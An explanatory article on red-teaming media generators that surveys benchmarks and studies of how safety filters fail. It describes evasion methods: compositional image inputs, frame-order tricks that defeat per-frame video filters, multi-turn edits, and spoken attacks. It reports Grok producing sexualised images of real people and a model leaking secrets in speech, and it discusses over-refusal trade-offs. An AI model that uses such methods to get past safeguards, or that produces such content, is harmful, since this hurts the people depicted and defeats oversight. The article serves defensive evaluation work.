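# Red teaming of image, audio and video generators: what it misses, and what release delays, provenance tools and other safeguards add

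## What is red teaming, and what changes when a model makes pictures, sound or video?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how it fails, so that its developer can fix the failures before someone exploits them. The attackers may be employees, hired specialists, members of the public or other AI models. They try to get harmful output from the system, such as instructions for making a weapon or a fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs. Researchers developed most of the methods on language models, which produce text, and later applied them to media generators, which produce images, audio or video. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone. At that volume, a failure that occurred once in a million images would occur about 4,000 times a week.

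By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for the group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security specialists later borrowed it (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise (*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made AI red teaming part of federal policy and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

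### How an exercise runs

A red team starts by choosing the harms to look for. If a company wants to know whether its image generator will make fake news photographs of real politicians, the team needs a rule for what counts as a failure. A cartoon probably doesn't count, a realistic picture of an arrest probably does, and a realistic picture of a handshake with a dictator is debatable. Somebody will later have to sort hundreds of outputs by that rule.

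Members then write attacks or use a program to generate them. An attack that tries to get round a model's safety measures is called a jailbreak. The team runs the attacks on a particular version of the system and keeps the outputs, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which are harmful. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) note in *Against The Achilles' Heel* that some text studies instead use only a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal such as "I am sorry". Pictures can't be checked this way, so a person or an image-reading model has to examine each one.

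The developer then changes the system, perhaps by retraining the model or adding a filter, and the team attacks again. The team needs new attacks as well as the old ones, because a fix may block one wording of a request but not another that produces the same picture. The fix may also block harmless requests.

Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for people planning red-teaming exercises. Several are easy to skip: which version of the model is being tested and with which safeguards on, whether the testers have about as much time and computing power as a real attacker, and who is responsible for fixing the problems they find.

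The source of a red team's attacks affects what the team can find. People who probe a system without a script can follow a hunch and find failures nobody had listed, but they are slow and drift towards whatever works. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to stay with kinds of harm that were easy to produce, which could leave harder ones untested.

Automated attack generation removes the limit on how many attacks testers can try. Lin and colleagues describe it as a search in which a program explores a space of possible prompts, scoring them against a goal and altering them until one succeeds. They observe that such searches scale well but often lack diversity, and suggest using human discoveries to guide them.

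A fixed benchmark is a set list of test prompts that a developer runs unchanged on each new version of a model. It lets the developer compare versions, but it cannot reveal a failure that no prompt on the list triggers. Developers can use the results of one approach to build another. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports that the company built an automated test for its image generator from thousands of conversations in which human testers had attacked the system.

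### Attack success rate, recall and over-refusal

The main measure is usually the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that produce the intended harmful output. A filter's recall is the share of harmful items it catches. Over-refusal means blocking a harmless request or output. Lin and colleagues call it "overkill" and give the example of a chatbot that declines to explain "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

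Suppose testers send 100 attacks to an image generator with a filter on its output. The generator makes a harmful picture in 40 cases and a harmless one in the other 60. The filter blocks 36 of the 40 harmful pictures, so its recall is 90%. The other 4 get through, so the attack success rate is 4%. The testers also send 200 ordinary requests, and the system blocks 10 of them, an over-refusal rate of 5%. Now suppose the attackers improve, and the generator makes a harmful picture in 80 cases out of 100. The same filter, still with 90% recall, lets 8 through, and the attack success rate doubles to 8%.

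Over-refusal should be measured alongside the other two because a system that blocked everything would score perfectly on both. OpenAI published figures in 2025 that show the trade-off between safety and compliance. With only the prompt and output filters running, the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases in its red-teaming data and complied with 94.1% of permissible requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the safety figure rose 1.6 percentage points to 97.1%, while the compliance figure fell 8.5 points to 85.6%.

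Attack success rates are hard to compare across studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine one attack method that scores 65% and another that scores 40% on the same system. The difference applies only to those particular attacks, settings and verdicts. To conclude that one method is better in general, or to use similar figures to conclude that one system is safer than another, a researcher has to treat the rates as estimates of something wider. That requires defining harmful output precisely, describing the range of things attackers want, and stating the conditions they work under. If two studies differ on any of these, their rates may not measure the same quantity. The judge that decides whether each attack succeeded adds another source of error, since it only approximates the researcher's definition of harmful output.

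The number of tries matters especially for media generators, which usually give a different result each time a user repeats a request. Some studies count a single try per attack and others take the best of many. If an attack works 2% of the time and the tries are independent, a person who makes 50 tries has about a 64% chance of at least one success. Researchers could therefore accurately report the same weakness as 2% or 64%, depending on how many tries they count.

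### Media going in and media coming out

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, image, audio or video, and a model can take in one modality and produce another. "Multimodal testing" can therefore mean testing how a model responds to the media it receives or testing the media it produces. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) separates models that accept images, sound or video and answer in text from models that produce visual media.

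Testers of a chatbot that reads photographs check whether a picture can make it give a harmful answer. Lee and colleagues, whose work Feffer and colleagues summarise, found that adding a related image to a harmful question made a harmful text answer more likely. With a media generator, the harm is instead in the picture or recording itself, and it can affect someone who never used the system, such as the person whose face or voice appears in it.

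Both jobs apply to systems that read and produce media. For example, a user can upload a photograph and ask for an altered version. The original is an input, and the altered version is the output that may do damage. Showing that such a system describes uploaded photographs safely gives little evidence that it edits them safely.

A conditioning input is anything the user supplies to steer a generator, such as a written prompt, a photo, a voice sample or a clip. An encoder converts it into numbers. Diffusion models are the most common design for image and video generators in the survey by Liu and colleagues. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the encoded prompt, until an image remains. A video generator does similar work on each frame and needs a further component to keep motion and transitions coherent between frames. Instead of diffusion, some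 newer systems use a single network that predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words.

Developers build a safety stack around the generator, made up of filters, product limits and account rules that control its inputs and outputs. Many of the filters are guard models, separate models that check whether an input or output breaks the rules. The stack described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) can block content at several points. A language model checks the request before it goes to the image generator. A second model, which processes both text and images, then checks the prompt and any uploaded picture, including in combination, because a harmless photo and a harmless-looking instruction can produce a malicious edit. It also checks the finished image before the user sees it. For biological misuse, OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards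 and can suspend accounts.

These safeguards are all separate from the generator, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can run it without them. The only protections left are those that training built into the model.

Live video can't be checked in full before it is shown, because viewers see the stream while the model is still producing it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system that Runway, a video-generation company, has designed to deal with this. The system checks the inputs quickly, sends frames to a guard model during the stream and halts the stream if a frame fails. The check takes under half a second on average. In Runway's tests, borderline inputs sometimes produced a glimpse of prohibited content before the stream stopped. The company checks the complete video again before anyone can download or share it, because a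 video can be unacceptable even if each frame is acceptable.

### What a result can establish

A single successful attack, such as one that produces a harmful image, proves that a failure exists, provided the output was judged correctly. Unsuccessful attacks prove much less. If 300 attacks drawn at random from a well-defined population all fail, testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the attacks in that population succeed. But real attackers don't choose at random from the testers' population. They look for attacks the testers left out and reuse whatever works.

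On a fixed set of prompts that OpenAI wrote to elicit forbidden images, one of the two Images 2.5 models produced a safe image 77.0% of the time, safeguards blocked 21.9% of attempts, and the remaining 1.09% produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user. OpenAI says that the prompts do not represent ordinary traffic and that the findings apply only to that test set and the configurations it tested. The 1.09% figure therefore does not measure how often everyday use produces harmful images, and a determined person could succeed more often.

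It is also unclear what a developer has done when it reports that it red-teamed a model. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises made public by early 2024, all on chatbots or other language models, and found wide differences in purpose and method. Some developers ran a single round, while others used early rounds to decide where to look next. Some testers looked for threats to national security and others for anything "harmful". Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while visitors at a live event could complete only one task each. Only three of the six led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, including one whose full set of 38,961 attacks was released. The 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed vary as much. People attacked by hand in 20 of them and with help from AI in 42, while the rest used automated search or targeted a particular component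 of the system.

None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming has value as one kind of evaluation among several, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a visible precaution that reassures people more than it protects them. Their sample was small and drawn from news stories and public reports, and companies may do more than they disclose. They also found that every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They are therefore criticising the claims people make for red teaming rather than the practice itself, and the evidence for that narrower criticism is good.

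Later work suggests that practitioners still define red teaming differently. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), those at contracting firms described it as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while others stressed finding harmful content before release. One team worked from a preset list of keywords, which limited the harms it could assess. Keyword lists are designed for text, so they can miss harm that appears only in an image.

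Since testing before release cannot rule out failure, developers add safeguards that do not depend on testers finding every fault. One is staged release, which means opening a model or feature to the public in steps and lifting limits as evidence comes in. OpenAI calls a similar idea iterative deployment. Another is provenance, which is information about where a media file came from and how it has changed. A developer can supply it through C2PA metadata, a cryptographically signed record attached to the file, or through an invisible watermark, a signal in the pixels or sound that a matching detector can read.

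## Why do tests written for text miss failures in other media?

A safety test for a chatbot usually pairs a harmful request with the refusal that should follow. The tester can judge the model's behavior by reading the request and the reply, because any harm is in the words. With pictures, speech and video, the harm is often not in the words. A harmless request can produce a harmful picture, two innocent photographs can combine into a malicious one, and a recording can do damage through the voice alone. A system with all of these faults could still pass every test in a text suite.

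### Harm that appears only in the output

A short prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified, and the generator fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. Suppose someone asks for a birthday card showing a clumsy chef with a pile of carrots. Most of the pictures show carrots on the floor, but one shows a badly cut hand. Blocking the request would be over-refusal, because the request itself was harmless. The tester has to generate the picture, probably many times, to find out whether anything is wrong.

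A test suite written for text could even record this failure as a success, because the generator complied with a harmless prompt, which is the expected response.

In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that appear safe but produce harmful images. They counted an attack as successful only if it met both conditions, so a test that examined prompts alone would find none of these failures. They found them in ordinary open models, in models with extra safety training and in a commercial service.

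### Harmless inputs that combine

Compositional harm arises from combining inputs that are each harmless alone. For example, a user uploads a press photograph of a politician and a picture of the inside of a police van, and asks the generator to put him in the back seat. Both photographs and the instruction are harmless, but the result is a fake image of his arrest.

In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of such combinations using only images. For most of it, they started from a harmful scenario, split it into visual cues and generated a harmless image for each cue. One set suggests an overdose through separate pictures of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. A checker has to find the relevant object in each picture and work out how the objects are related, while ignoring coincidences.

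OpenAI's moderation service caught only 16% of the unsafe image sets. It was meant for one image at a time, so Lv and colleagues had to merge each set into a single picture, which probably made the task harder. The language model GPT-5.4 caught 76% of the unsafe sets when it received the images separately and 59% when they were merged. Being more suspicious of combinations also leads to more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% of the unsafe sets but correctly cleared only 67% of the harmless ones.

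The researchers built most of these sets from images that are harmless on their own, so the results don't measure how common the problem is. Better evidence comes from X, the social network, where users can ask the chatbot Grok to edit pictures in public. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, analysed about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok produced an image. They confirmed 1,526 in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok supplied it. Three-quarters of these involved at least two kinds of change, such as a new outfit and a new pose. In 28%, the user wanted a particular costume and typically supplied one picture of the person and another of the clothes.

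Many of the requests were blunt, and 42% asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity. A decent text filter should catch a good share of those. But Fontana and colleagues also found many small edits to fabric, hemlines or camera angle that would look harmless on their own. They concluded that a safeguard has to assess the whole conversation, including the uploaded pictures and the cumulative effect of the edits. A suite of single prompts doesn't test whether a safeguard can do this.

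### Meaning that builds over time

In a short video, a man takes a wallet from his pocket and slips it into a stranger's bag. Played backwards, the clip shows him stealing it. Both versions contain the same frames, none of which is objectionable.

Many video filters come from image moderation and score frames one at a time. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, prove that such a filter cannot tell the two versions apart. Let s(f) be the harm score that the filter gives to a frame f. The filter takes the highest score in the clip,

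b(V) = max s(f), over all frames f in the clip V,

and blocks the clip if b(V) is above some threshold. Rearranging the frames doesn't change the scores, so it doesn't change the highest one either. If the filter passes the innocent version, it must pass the theft as well, wherever the threshold is set. The same argument applies to a model that looks at the whole video but averages its frames without regard to their order.

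Filters may also miss a harmful frame that falls between samples, since they often check only some frames to save computing power. The filter that Cao and colleagues tested checked 8 frames out of 97. It passed 107 clips that an AI judge, reading frames in order, rated harmful. Scoring every frame would have caught 35 of them, but the filter would not have flagged any frame in the other 72.

To find out whether people agreed with the AI judge, the researchers showed clips to 110 participants, each of whom saw them in only one form. The results are strong evidence that the order of events mattered. Participants would have blocked 70.6% of the clips in their proper order, but only 16.0% when the frames were shuffled and 12.9% when they were reversed, compared with 5.0% of harmless clips. People who saw only eight still pictures in the right order would have blocked 59.8%, so most of the harm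 remained without smooth motion.

The finding is limited because Cao and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of a typical safety stack, not a company's live service, and because the result depends on the kind of harm. For a third of the targets involving harmful actions that unfold in innocuous stages, at least one of four tries with ordinary benchmark prompts produced a clip that got past the filter. The same kind of prompt never did so for harms that depend on an implied connection between things in the scene.

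Checking the complete video, as Runway does before download, helps with the wallet example only if the check considers the order of frames.

### What a transcript leaves out

A voice assistant should give instructions to an adult who asks how to drill a hole in a wall, but it should tell a young child to fetch an adult, even when the transcripts of their requests are identical.

This case comes from *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 22 tasks for models that listen to speech. Some tasks contain harmful words, while in others the words are harmless and the risk comes from who is speaking, how they sound or who else is in the room. For the drill question and others like it, the researchers changed only the voice, from an adult's to a child's. GPT-4o-Audio answered every one of the child's questions as if an adult had asked. The best of the eight models tested took account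 of the child about half the time.

Wang and colleagues then added the missing fact to the transcript, stating that the speaker was a child. With this information, the safest of three text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The leading speech models could also usually identify the relevant cue, such as a child's voice, when asked about it directly. An assistant could therefore pass separate tests of safety knowledge and hearing but still tell a child how to use a power drill. The researchers call this the speech grounding gap.

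Most of the voices were synthetic, but scores changed by only about three percentage points on average when people recorded the same scripts for four of the conditions. Before each question of this type, the researchers also reminded the models that voices and background sounds might matter. Ordinary users don't give this reminder, so the models may perform worse in everyday use.

These tests concern speech going into a model, but a filter that checks generated speech using only a transcript loses information in the same way. "I'll be home late tonight" is harmless in an actor's voice but may be part of a deception in the cloned voice of someone's daughter. The transcripts are identical, so the filter has to treat both recordings the same, just as the frame-by-frame filter does with the wallet.

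### Facts that are not in the file

A professional model agrees to let a shop generate pictures of her in its swimwear. If a former colleague generates an identical picture without asking her, that picture violates her consent even though the shop's does not.

Whether generated media misleads people can also depend on what accompanies it. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) gives the example of a generated protest scene, which may be harmless alongside accurate information but harmful with a caption that says it shows a real event. Someone may add that caption long after the scene is generated.

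When Fontana and colleagues tried to classify the Grok images, they could not check who had made a request or whether the person shown had agreed to it, so they relied on the wording. In 57 of the 1,526 cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 they referred to someone else. Most of the images were therefore probably non-consensual, but the wording can't establish consent in any individual case, because a user can lie about being the person shown and someone may have permission to edit a friend's photo.

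Social media companies can use evidence from outside the file to judge consent. The Oversight Board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* lists the signs Meta uses to establish a lack of consent, including a report from the person depicted, captions or comments that suggest revenge, and reports from police or the media. In the case under review, Meta said it had no indication that a video showed a real person, because that person had not reported it. The Board wants Meta to treat AI-generated impersonation as non-consensual by default.

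A red team working before release has none of these signs, since nobody has yet posted or reported the image, so it has to adopt a presumption like the Board's. It can workably count every realistic sexual image of a recognisable person as a failure, because that rule would affect few legitimate uses. A similar rule for realistic pictures of protests would be much harder to defend, because it would also count illustrations for novels and history lessons as failures.

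### The difficulty of judging media

If a team generates ten ten-second video clips from each of 300 prompts, one person would need more than eight hours to watch them all once. Generating only one clip per prompt would save time, but a single result is unreliable. When Cao and colleagues compared two clips generated for the same target, the verdicts on whether a harmful clip had got past the filter differed for 32% of targets.

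People also disagree about what they see. Three members of Fontana's team independently labelled 200 Grok conversations, and their agreement scores were about 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but they still disagreed on basic questions: whether the picture showed a real person, whether the original and the edit showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate.

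An AI judge is faster than a person and makes different mistakes. In the Grok study, a model flagged 2,643 conversations as successful abuse, but a person who reviewed them confirmed only 1,526. The researchers used one reviewer for this stage to limit how many people saw disturbing pictures, so there was no second opinion. The choice of judge can also change the measured success rate of an attack. Ma and colleagues report that an existing testing tool succeeded against one image generator 45% of the time according to one AI judge and 34% according to another.

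Suitable AI judges for sound and video are still scarce. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that existing guard models often cannot process these media directly or lack training in judging their safety. The paper introduces a guard model for text, images, video and audio. AI judges for speech also need testing, and the available tests are narrow. The benchmark in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) consists of synthetic conversations in synthetic speech, with little of the background noise, interruption and variety of speakers found in real recordings. A judge could do well on it and still struggle with real recordings.

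### Counting the combinations

The number of input combinations to test grows quickly as a system accepts more types of input. If a system accepts text, images, audio and video, a user can supply one type alone (4 possibilities), two together (6), three together (4) or all four (1). That makes 15 combinations, of which 11 contain more than one type.

If testers also distinguish four styles of attack (for example, plain requests, misleading wording, gradual requests over several turns and automated search) and five categories of harm (for example, sexual content, violence, hate, deception and self-harm), the grid has 15 × 4 × 5 = 300 cells. A text-only suite that tries every style of attack for every category of harm covers 1 × 4 × 5 = 20 of them, or about 7%.

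Many of the other 280 cells won't matter for a particular product. For example, a system that does not accept audio has no audio cells to test. Liu and colleagues listed ten combinations of input and output among representative models in jailbreak research up to late 2024, of which two took text alone and six took text with one other type. Cells also differ in how many people use them and how much harm a failure does. The maker of a photo editor should probably spend far more effort testing for sexual images made from a text instruction and an uploaded photo than for hateful content made from a sound recording and a video.

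The count therefore measures the breadth of testing, not risk. A team could report 100% coverage after trying one weak attack in every cell and learn very little, while thorough tests of just 20 cells could cover nearly everything another team's users do.

The grid is a crude measure even of breadth. The video clips in the study by Cao and colleagues all came from written prompts, so they belong in the text-only cells. The sets of pictures that Lv and colleagues assembled all belong in the image-only cells. A tester who judged frames or pictures one at a time could fill those cells and still miss both kinds of failure.

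### Why refusals learned from text may not carry over

Nobody can test every cell, so it would help if models that learned to refuse harmful written requests also refused them in other forms. Developers partly rely on this. Models that accept pictures or video are usually built around a language model. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that these models typically inherit their safety from the language model, with little dedicated training. Unsafe pictures and videos are harder to collect than unsafe sentences, and some are illegal for testers to possess.

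The language model receives the encoded picture alongside the words of the request. Whether it then refuses depends on its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the input. Researchers can estimate which pattern of activations goes with refusal. They average the activations for harmful written requests that the model refuses, average those for harmless requests that it accepts, and subtract:

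refusal direction = average(refused) − average(accepted).

The more an input's activations point in this direction, the more the model tends to refuse. Researchers can also push the activations further in this direction and see whether refusals increase.

D'Incà and colleagues calculated the direction from text alone, then applied it to three models as they described safe and unsafe pictures. At most layers, this caused more refusals for unsafe pictures than for safe ones, so part of what the models had learned from text carried over to pictures. But it also caused many needless refusals. At one layer of Google's Gemma 3, the model refused to describe 96.4% of the safe pictures.

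This happened because even harmless pictures produced activations that pointed towards refusal, so the signal for "harmful" was mixed with a signal for "picture". The researchers estimated the picture signal by showing the models randomly coloured images with no content. When they subtracted it, safe and unsafe pictures separated much better.

Models can fail to refuse when a picture supplies the harmful part of a request, which Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) call cross-modal safety drift in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In their pilot experiment, a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the hazard was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the picture. To examine why, they compared pairs of requests with the same unsafe picture and the same intent, one worded explicitly and the other innocently. The model's activations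 represented the meaning of both versions similarly, but the explicit wording moved the model much closer to refusal.

The researchers read through 200 failures. In 37% of them, the model's answer ignored the dangerous thing in the picture. In the other 63%, the answer addressed it but raised no safety concern. For example, when a user asked about swapping parts of a "mechanical item", the model correctly identified the item as a firearm and gave general advice.

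Xiao and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input. At the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received about 16% of the attention given to text, while the harmful parts of pictures received about 3% of the attention given to images. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a model usually divides a picture into many more pieces than a short prompt has words, so each object in it would tend to get a smaller share anyway. The researchers found better evidence by changing the model's activations. They took the difference between activations for harmful text that the model refused and for harmful picture requests that it answered, and added it to the activations for the picture requests. The model's tendency to refuse those requests rose substantially, and at certain layers it rose much more than for harmless requests.

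Both groups found that the models already had some capacity to refuse harmful pictures, but that the pictures often failed to trigger it. The models they examined most closely are fairly small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and answer in text, so the results apply to media generators mainly through the language models that screen their prompts, uploads and outputs. A diffusion model does not refuse in this way. It turns any prompt into a picture unless a filter intervenes or training has removed the relevant content.

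### Failures that text and speech share

Speech gives some reason to think text testing is more useful than the argument so far suggests. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines omni-models, which process several kinds of media within a single network. Developers train these models to represent a spoken sentence in much the same way as the written one. Chen and colleagues argue that if the two representations are close enough, the model must behave similarly in both cases, including when it misbehaves.

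They put this as an inequality. Let δ be an upper limit on the KL divergence between the representations of spoken and written requests, a measure of difference that is zero when the two have the same distribution. Then

|P(unsafe reply to speech) − P(unsafe reply to text)| ≤ √(δ/2).

If δ is 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If δ is 2 or more, the limit is at least 100 points, so the inequality rules nothing out. An older kind of voice assistant transcribes speech and passes the words to a language model, and its δ is zero if the transcription is perfect. It has every failure of the text model, and the transcription also discards the child's voice.

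The researchers tested five models with 100 kinds of harmful request and scored each reply's compliance from 0 to 1. The models nearly always refused plain requests, with average scores of 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech. Three existing families of text attack scored between 0.71 and 0.87 in writing, and between 0.45 and 0.70 when spoken. Attacks that other researchers had designed specifically for audio scored between 0.23 and 0.62. A red team that tested only audio-specific attacks would have missed the most effective spoken attack in the study.

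The failures did not always carry over from text to speech. On InteractiveOmni, one family of attacks scored 0.83 in text but 0.35 in speech. Chen and colleagues estimated a KL divergence of 3.4, well outside the range in which the inequality applies. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the same attacks scored 0.84 in text and 0.75 in speech, with an estimated divergence of 0.02. These results fit the theory, but the researchers published such estimates for only two models. Close representations are enough for a failure to carry over, but they are not required, so a large divergence does not guarantee safety.

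Chen and colleagues found that written and spoken versions of plain harmful requests could also have similar internal representations, and suggest that defences may transfer along with failures. Wang and colleagues found that models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. But when users asked Gemini 3 Pro to repeat or reformat secrets such as account numbers and passwords, it disclosed them 24% of the time in text and 78% of the time in clear speech, although the words were the same.

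A failure found in text is therefore a good reason to look for the same failure in speech, especially in a model that represents text and speech similarly. A pass in text is much weaker evidence that the model will also pass in speech. Developers with a large text suite can have a program read it aloud at little cost, then keep the words and change the speaker, as Wang and colleagues did with the drill question.

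## How large is the gap when it is measured?

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, was among the first papers to count what safety testers had left out. It reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. The vast majority covered only text. Few covered images or combinations of text and images, four covered audio output, and none covered video.

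Rauh and colleagues suspect that researchers concentrated on text because chatbots spread first. A lack of systems to test doesn't explain the shortage, since convincing speech and music generators already existed. Even the text evaluations were narrow, with 23% of the 95 on bias or toxic content measuring how a model associated two genders with occupations. The review covered only English publications and left out tests for harmful video that nobody had yet applied to a generative system.

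*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark with 11 earlier ones for image and video generators. Seven of the 11 cover video, all from 2024 or later. But none of the 11 lets a tester supply a recording or a reference video, and none covers generated sound.

Counting tests shows where researchers have looked, but not how much more often models fail outside text. To measure that, researchers have to give the same model comparable harmful requests in several media and compare the results.

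### Text output and image output

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 models that handle both text and images, two commercial and 13 open. They started with short descriptions of something harmful, such as "knife attack". Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each into a target, a full description of the harmful picture or the text instruction that the test should produce. At least two people checked each target and the requests made from it.

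The researchers turned each of 781 image targets into four tasks. In the first, the user describes the picture in words. In the others, the user edits an existing picture, combines two pictures, or starts from a harmless image and reaches the target over four turns. They turned each of 1,226 text targets into three tasks: a written request, a picture of that request, and a picture with a question about it. That makes 781 × 4 + 1,226 × 3 = 6,802 cases.

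Three AI judges decided whether each output was harmful. The attack success rates below are averages of the three judges' verdicts, with each category of harm weighted equally.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Image editing | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Image composition | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Multi-turn editing | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Text to text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Image to text | 5.5% | 26.5% |
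| Image and text to text | 12.7% | 36.0% |

GPT-5 failed on average in 30% of the image-output tasks and 8% of the text-output tasks. For Gemini, the averages were 48% and 33%.

The comparison among the four image tasks is fairly well controlled because all four target the same pictures. GPT-5 was more likely to produce a harmful picture when the user split the target across two images than when the user described it in words. Gemini did about equally badly on those two tasks and worst on multi-turn editing. Testing with only single written prompts would therefore have underestimated both systems' failure rates, though on different tasks.

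The comparison between text and image output is weaker. The image and text targets cover different harms. For example, only the text set includes cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm, and only the image set includes violations of legal rights such as copyright. The researchers also disguised the requests differently. They placed the harmful element of a picture in a plausible scene but presented many text requests as routine jobs, such as translating a sentence. If one disguise works better than the other, the difference will change the measured gap.

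Another problem is that Gemini's figures come from two models. Lee and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on the image tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the text tasks. They also used Flash Image to make the harmless starting pictures, and dropped any case in which it refused. This may have removed some cases that Gemini would have blocked, but not those that only GPT-5 would have blocked. The table is therefore a poor basis for deciding which company's system was safer.

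Still, the direction of the gap is fairly consistent. Twelve of the 15 models produce both text and images, and 11 of those 12 failed more often on text-to-image than on text-to-text requests. The other, Nexus-GEN, had nearly equal rates. When all tasks are averaged, nine of the 12 did worse with image output.

A low failure rate can also mean that a model is incompetent. One open model, Show-o, produced no harmful answers when the request was a picture of written words. The judges gave a refusal a risk rating of 0 and a harmless answer a rating of 1, and Show-o's average was 1.00. It apparently gave harmless answers instead of refusing, probably because it couldn't read the requests. Its successor, Show-o2, failed on 13.2% of the same cases.

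How the commercial systems refused requests suggests one reason for their gap. GPT-5 usually refused text requests with a written reply. For image requests, OpenAI's and Google's systems returned only an error or no output, probably because separate filters had blocked the requests. GPT-5's text and image scores may therefore reflect different safeguards. Both companies have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date.

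### A second benchmark, with mixed results

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark of 2,939 malicious requests across seven tasks, including 630 requests for text, 390 for new images and 229 for edits to images. It found no consistent gap between text and image output in the open models. Emu3 produced harmful output for 80.8% of the text requests but only 15.4% of the image requests, while Show-o2 did so for 9.7% of the text requests and 20.8% of the image requests. Bagel, Janus-Pro, JanusFlow and Harmon also produced harmful output more often for text requests, and Tar-1.5B did so more often for image requests.

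None of these seven models refused any image requests. When they didn't produce a harmful picture, they had presumably drawn something milder than the user asked for or drawn it badly. Peng and colleagues attribute the lack of refusals to the separate generation process that open models of this type use for images. Editing was the least safe of the seven tasks. Bagel produced harmful images for half of the editing requests, compared with 22% of the requests for new images.

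The two benchmarks also give very different failure rates for the same model. Show-o2 failed on 54.1% of the text-to-text cases in UniSAFE and 9.7% of the text requests in Uni-SafeBench. For text-to-image requests, the figures were 65.8% and 20.8%. The model may have run with different settings, but most of the difference probably comes from the benchmarks' different requests and judges.

Uni-SafeBench gives clearer evidence about what happens when developers convert a language model into one that also makes images. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.9% of the text requests. Three models converted from it gave harmful answers to 9.7% (Show-o2), 25.7% (Tar-7B) and 46.3% (Bagel).

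To see why, Peng and colleagues measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with a word typical of refusals. The probability was 94% for the original model, 17% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for Bagel. The conversions changed both the models' design and their training data, so the experiment can't identify which change caused the drop. But it shows that a developer could not have relied on the original model's safety score to judge the converted models, even for text.

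### The same request in different forms

Text and image output are hard to compare because the requests differ. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by converting the same 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, giving 23,328 cases. The forms include plain text, speech, and text combined with pictures, video or sound. The models always answer in text, so the results show the effect of the input media but don't cover generated pictures or sound.

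The researchers also dealt with the problem that a model may seem safe because it hasn't understood the request. They calculated a conditional attack success rate:

conditional rate = harmful answers to requests the model understood ÷ all requests the model understood.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, understands 600 of them and gives harmful answers to 90 of those. Its ordinary attack success rate is 9%, but its conditional rate, which counts only the requests it understood, is 15%.

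Gemini 2.5 Flash had a conditional rate of 4.1% when requests used one medium, 18.1% when they used two, and 26.2% when they combined sound, a picture or video, and text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose less, from 5.3% to 7.8% and then 10.8%. The rate for the open model MiniCPM-o 2.6 rose from 15.9% to 58.8%. Adding media made all three models less safe, but by very different amounts, so a developer can't assume that a gap typical of other models applies to its own.

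### Generators that accept text, images, sound and video

Jiang and colleagues made the broadest measurements of generators that produce video with sound. Their benchmark has 11,024 requests and covers all 11 combinations of two or more input types from text, images, audio and video. In 2,350 requests every input was harmful on its own, in 7,224 only some were, and in 1,450 none was. The harmful aim was open in some requests and hidden in others by a disguise, small alterations to the input or a sequence of harmless-looking events.

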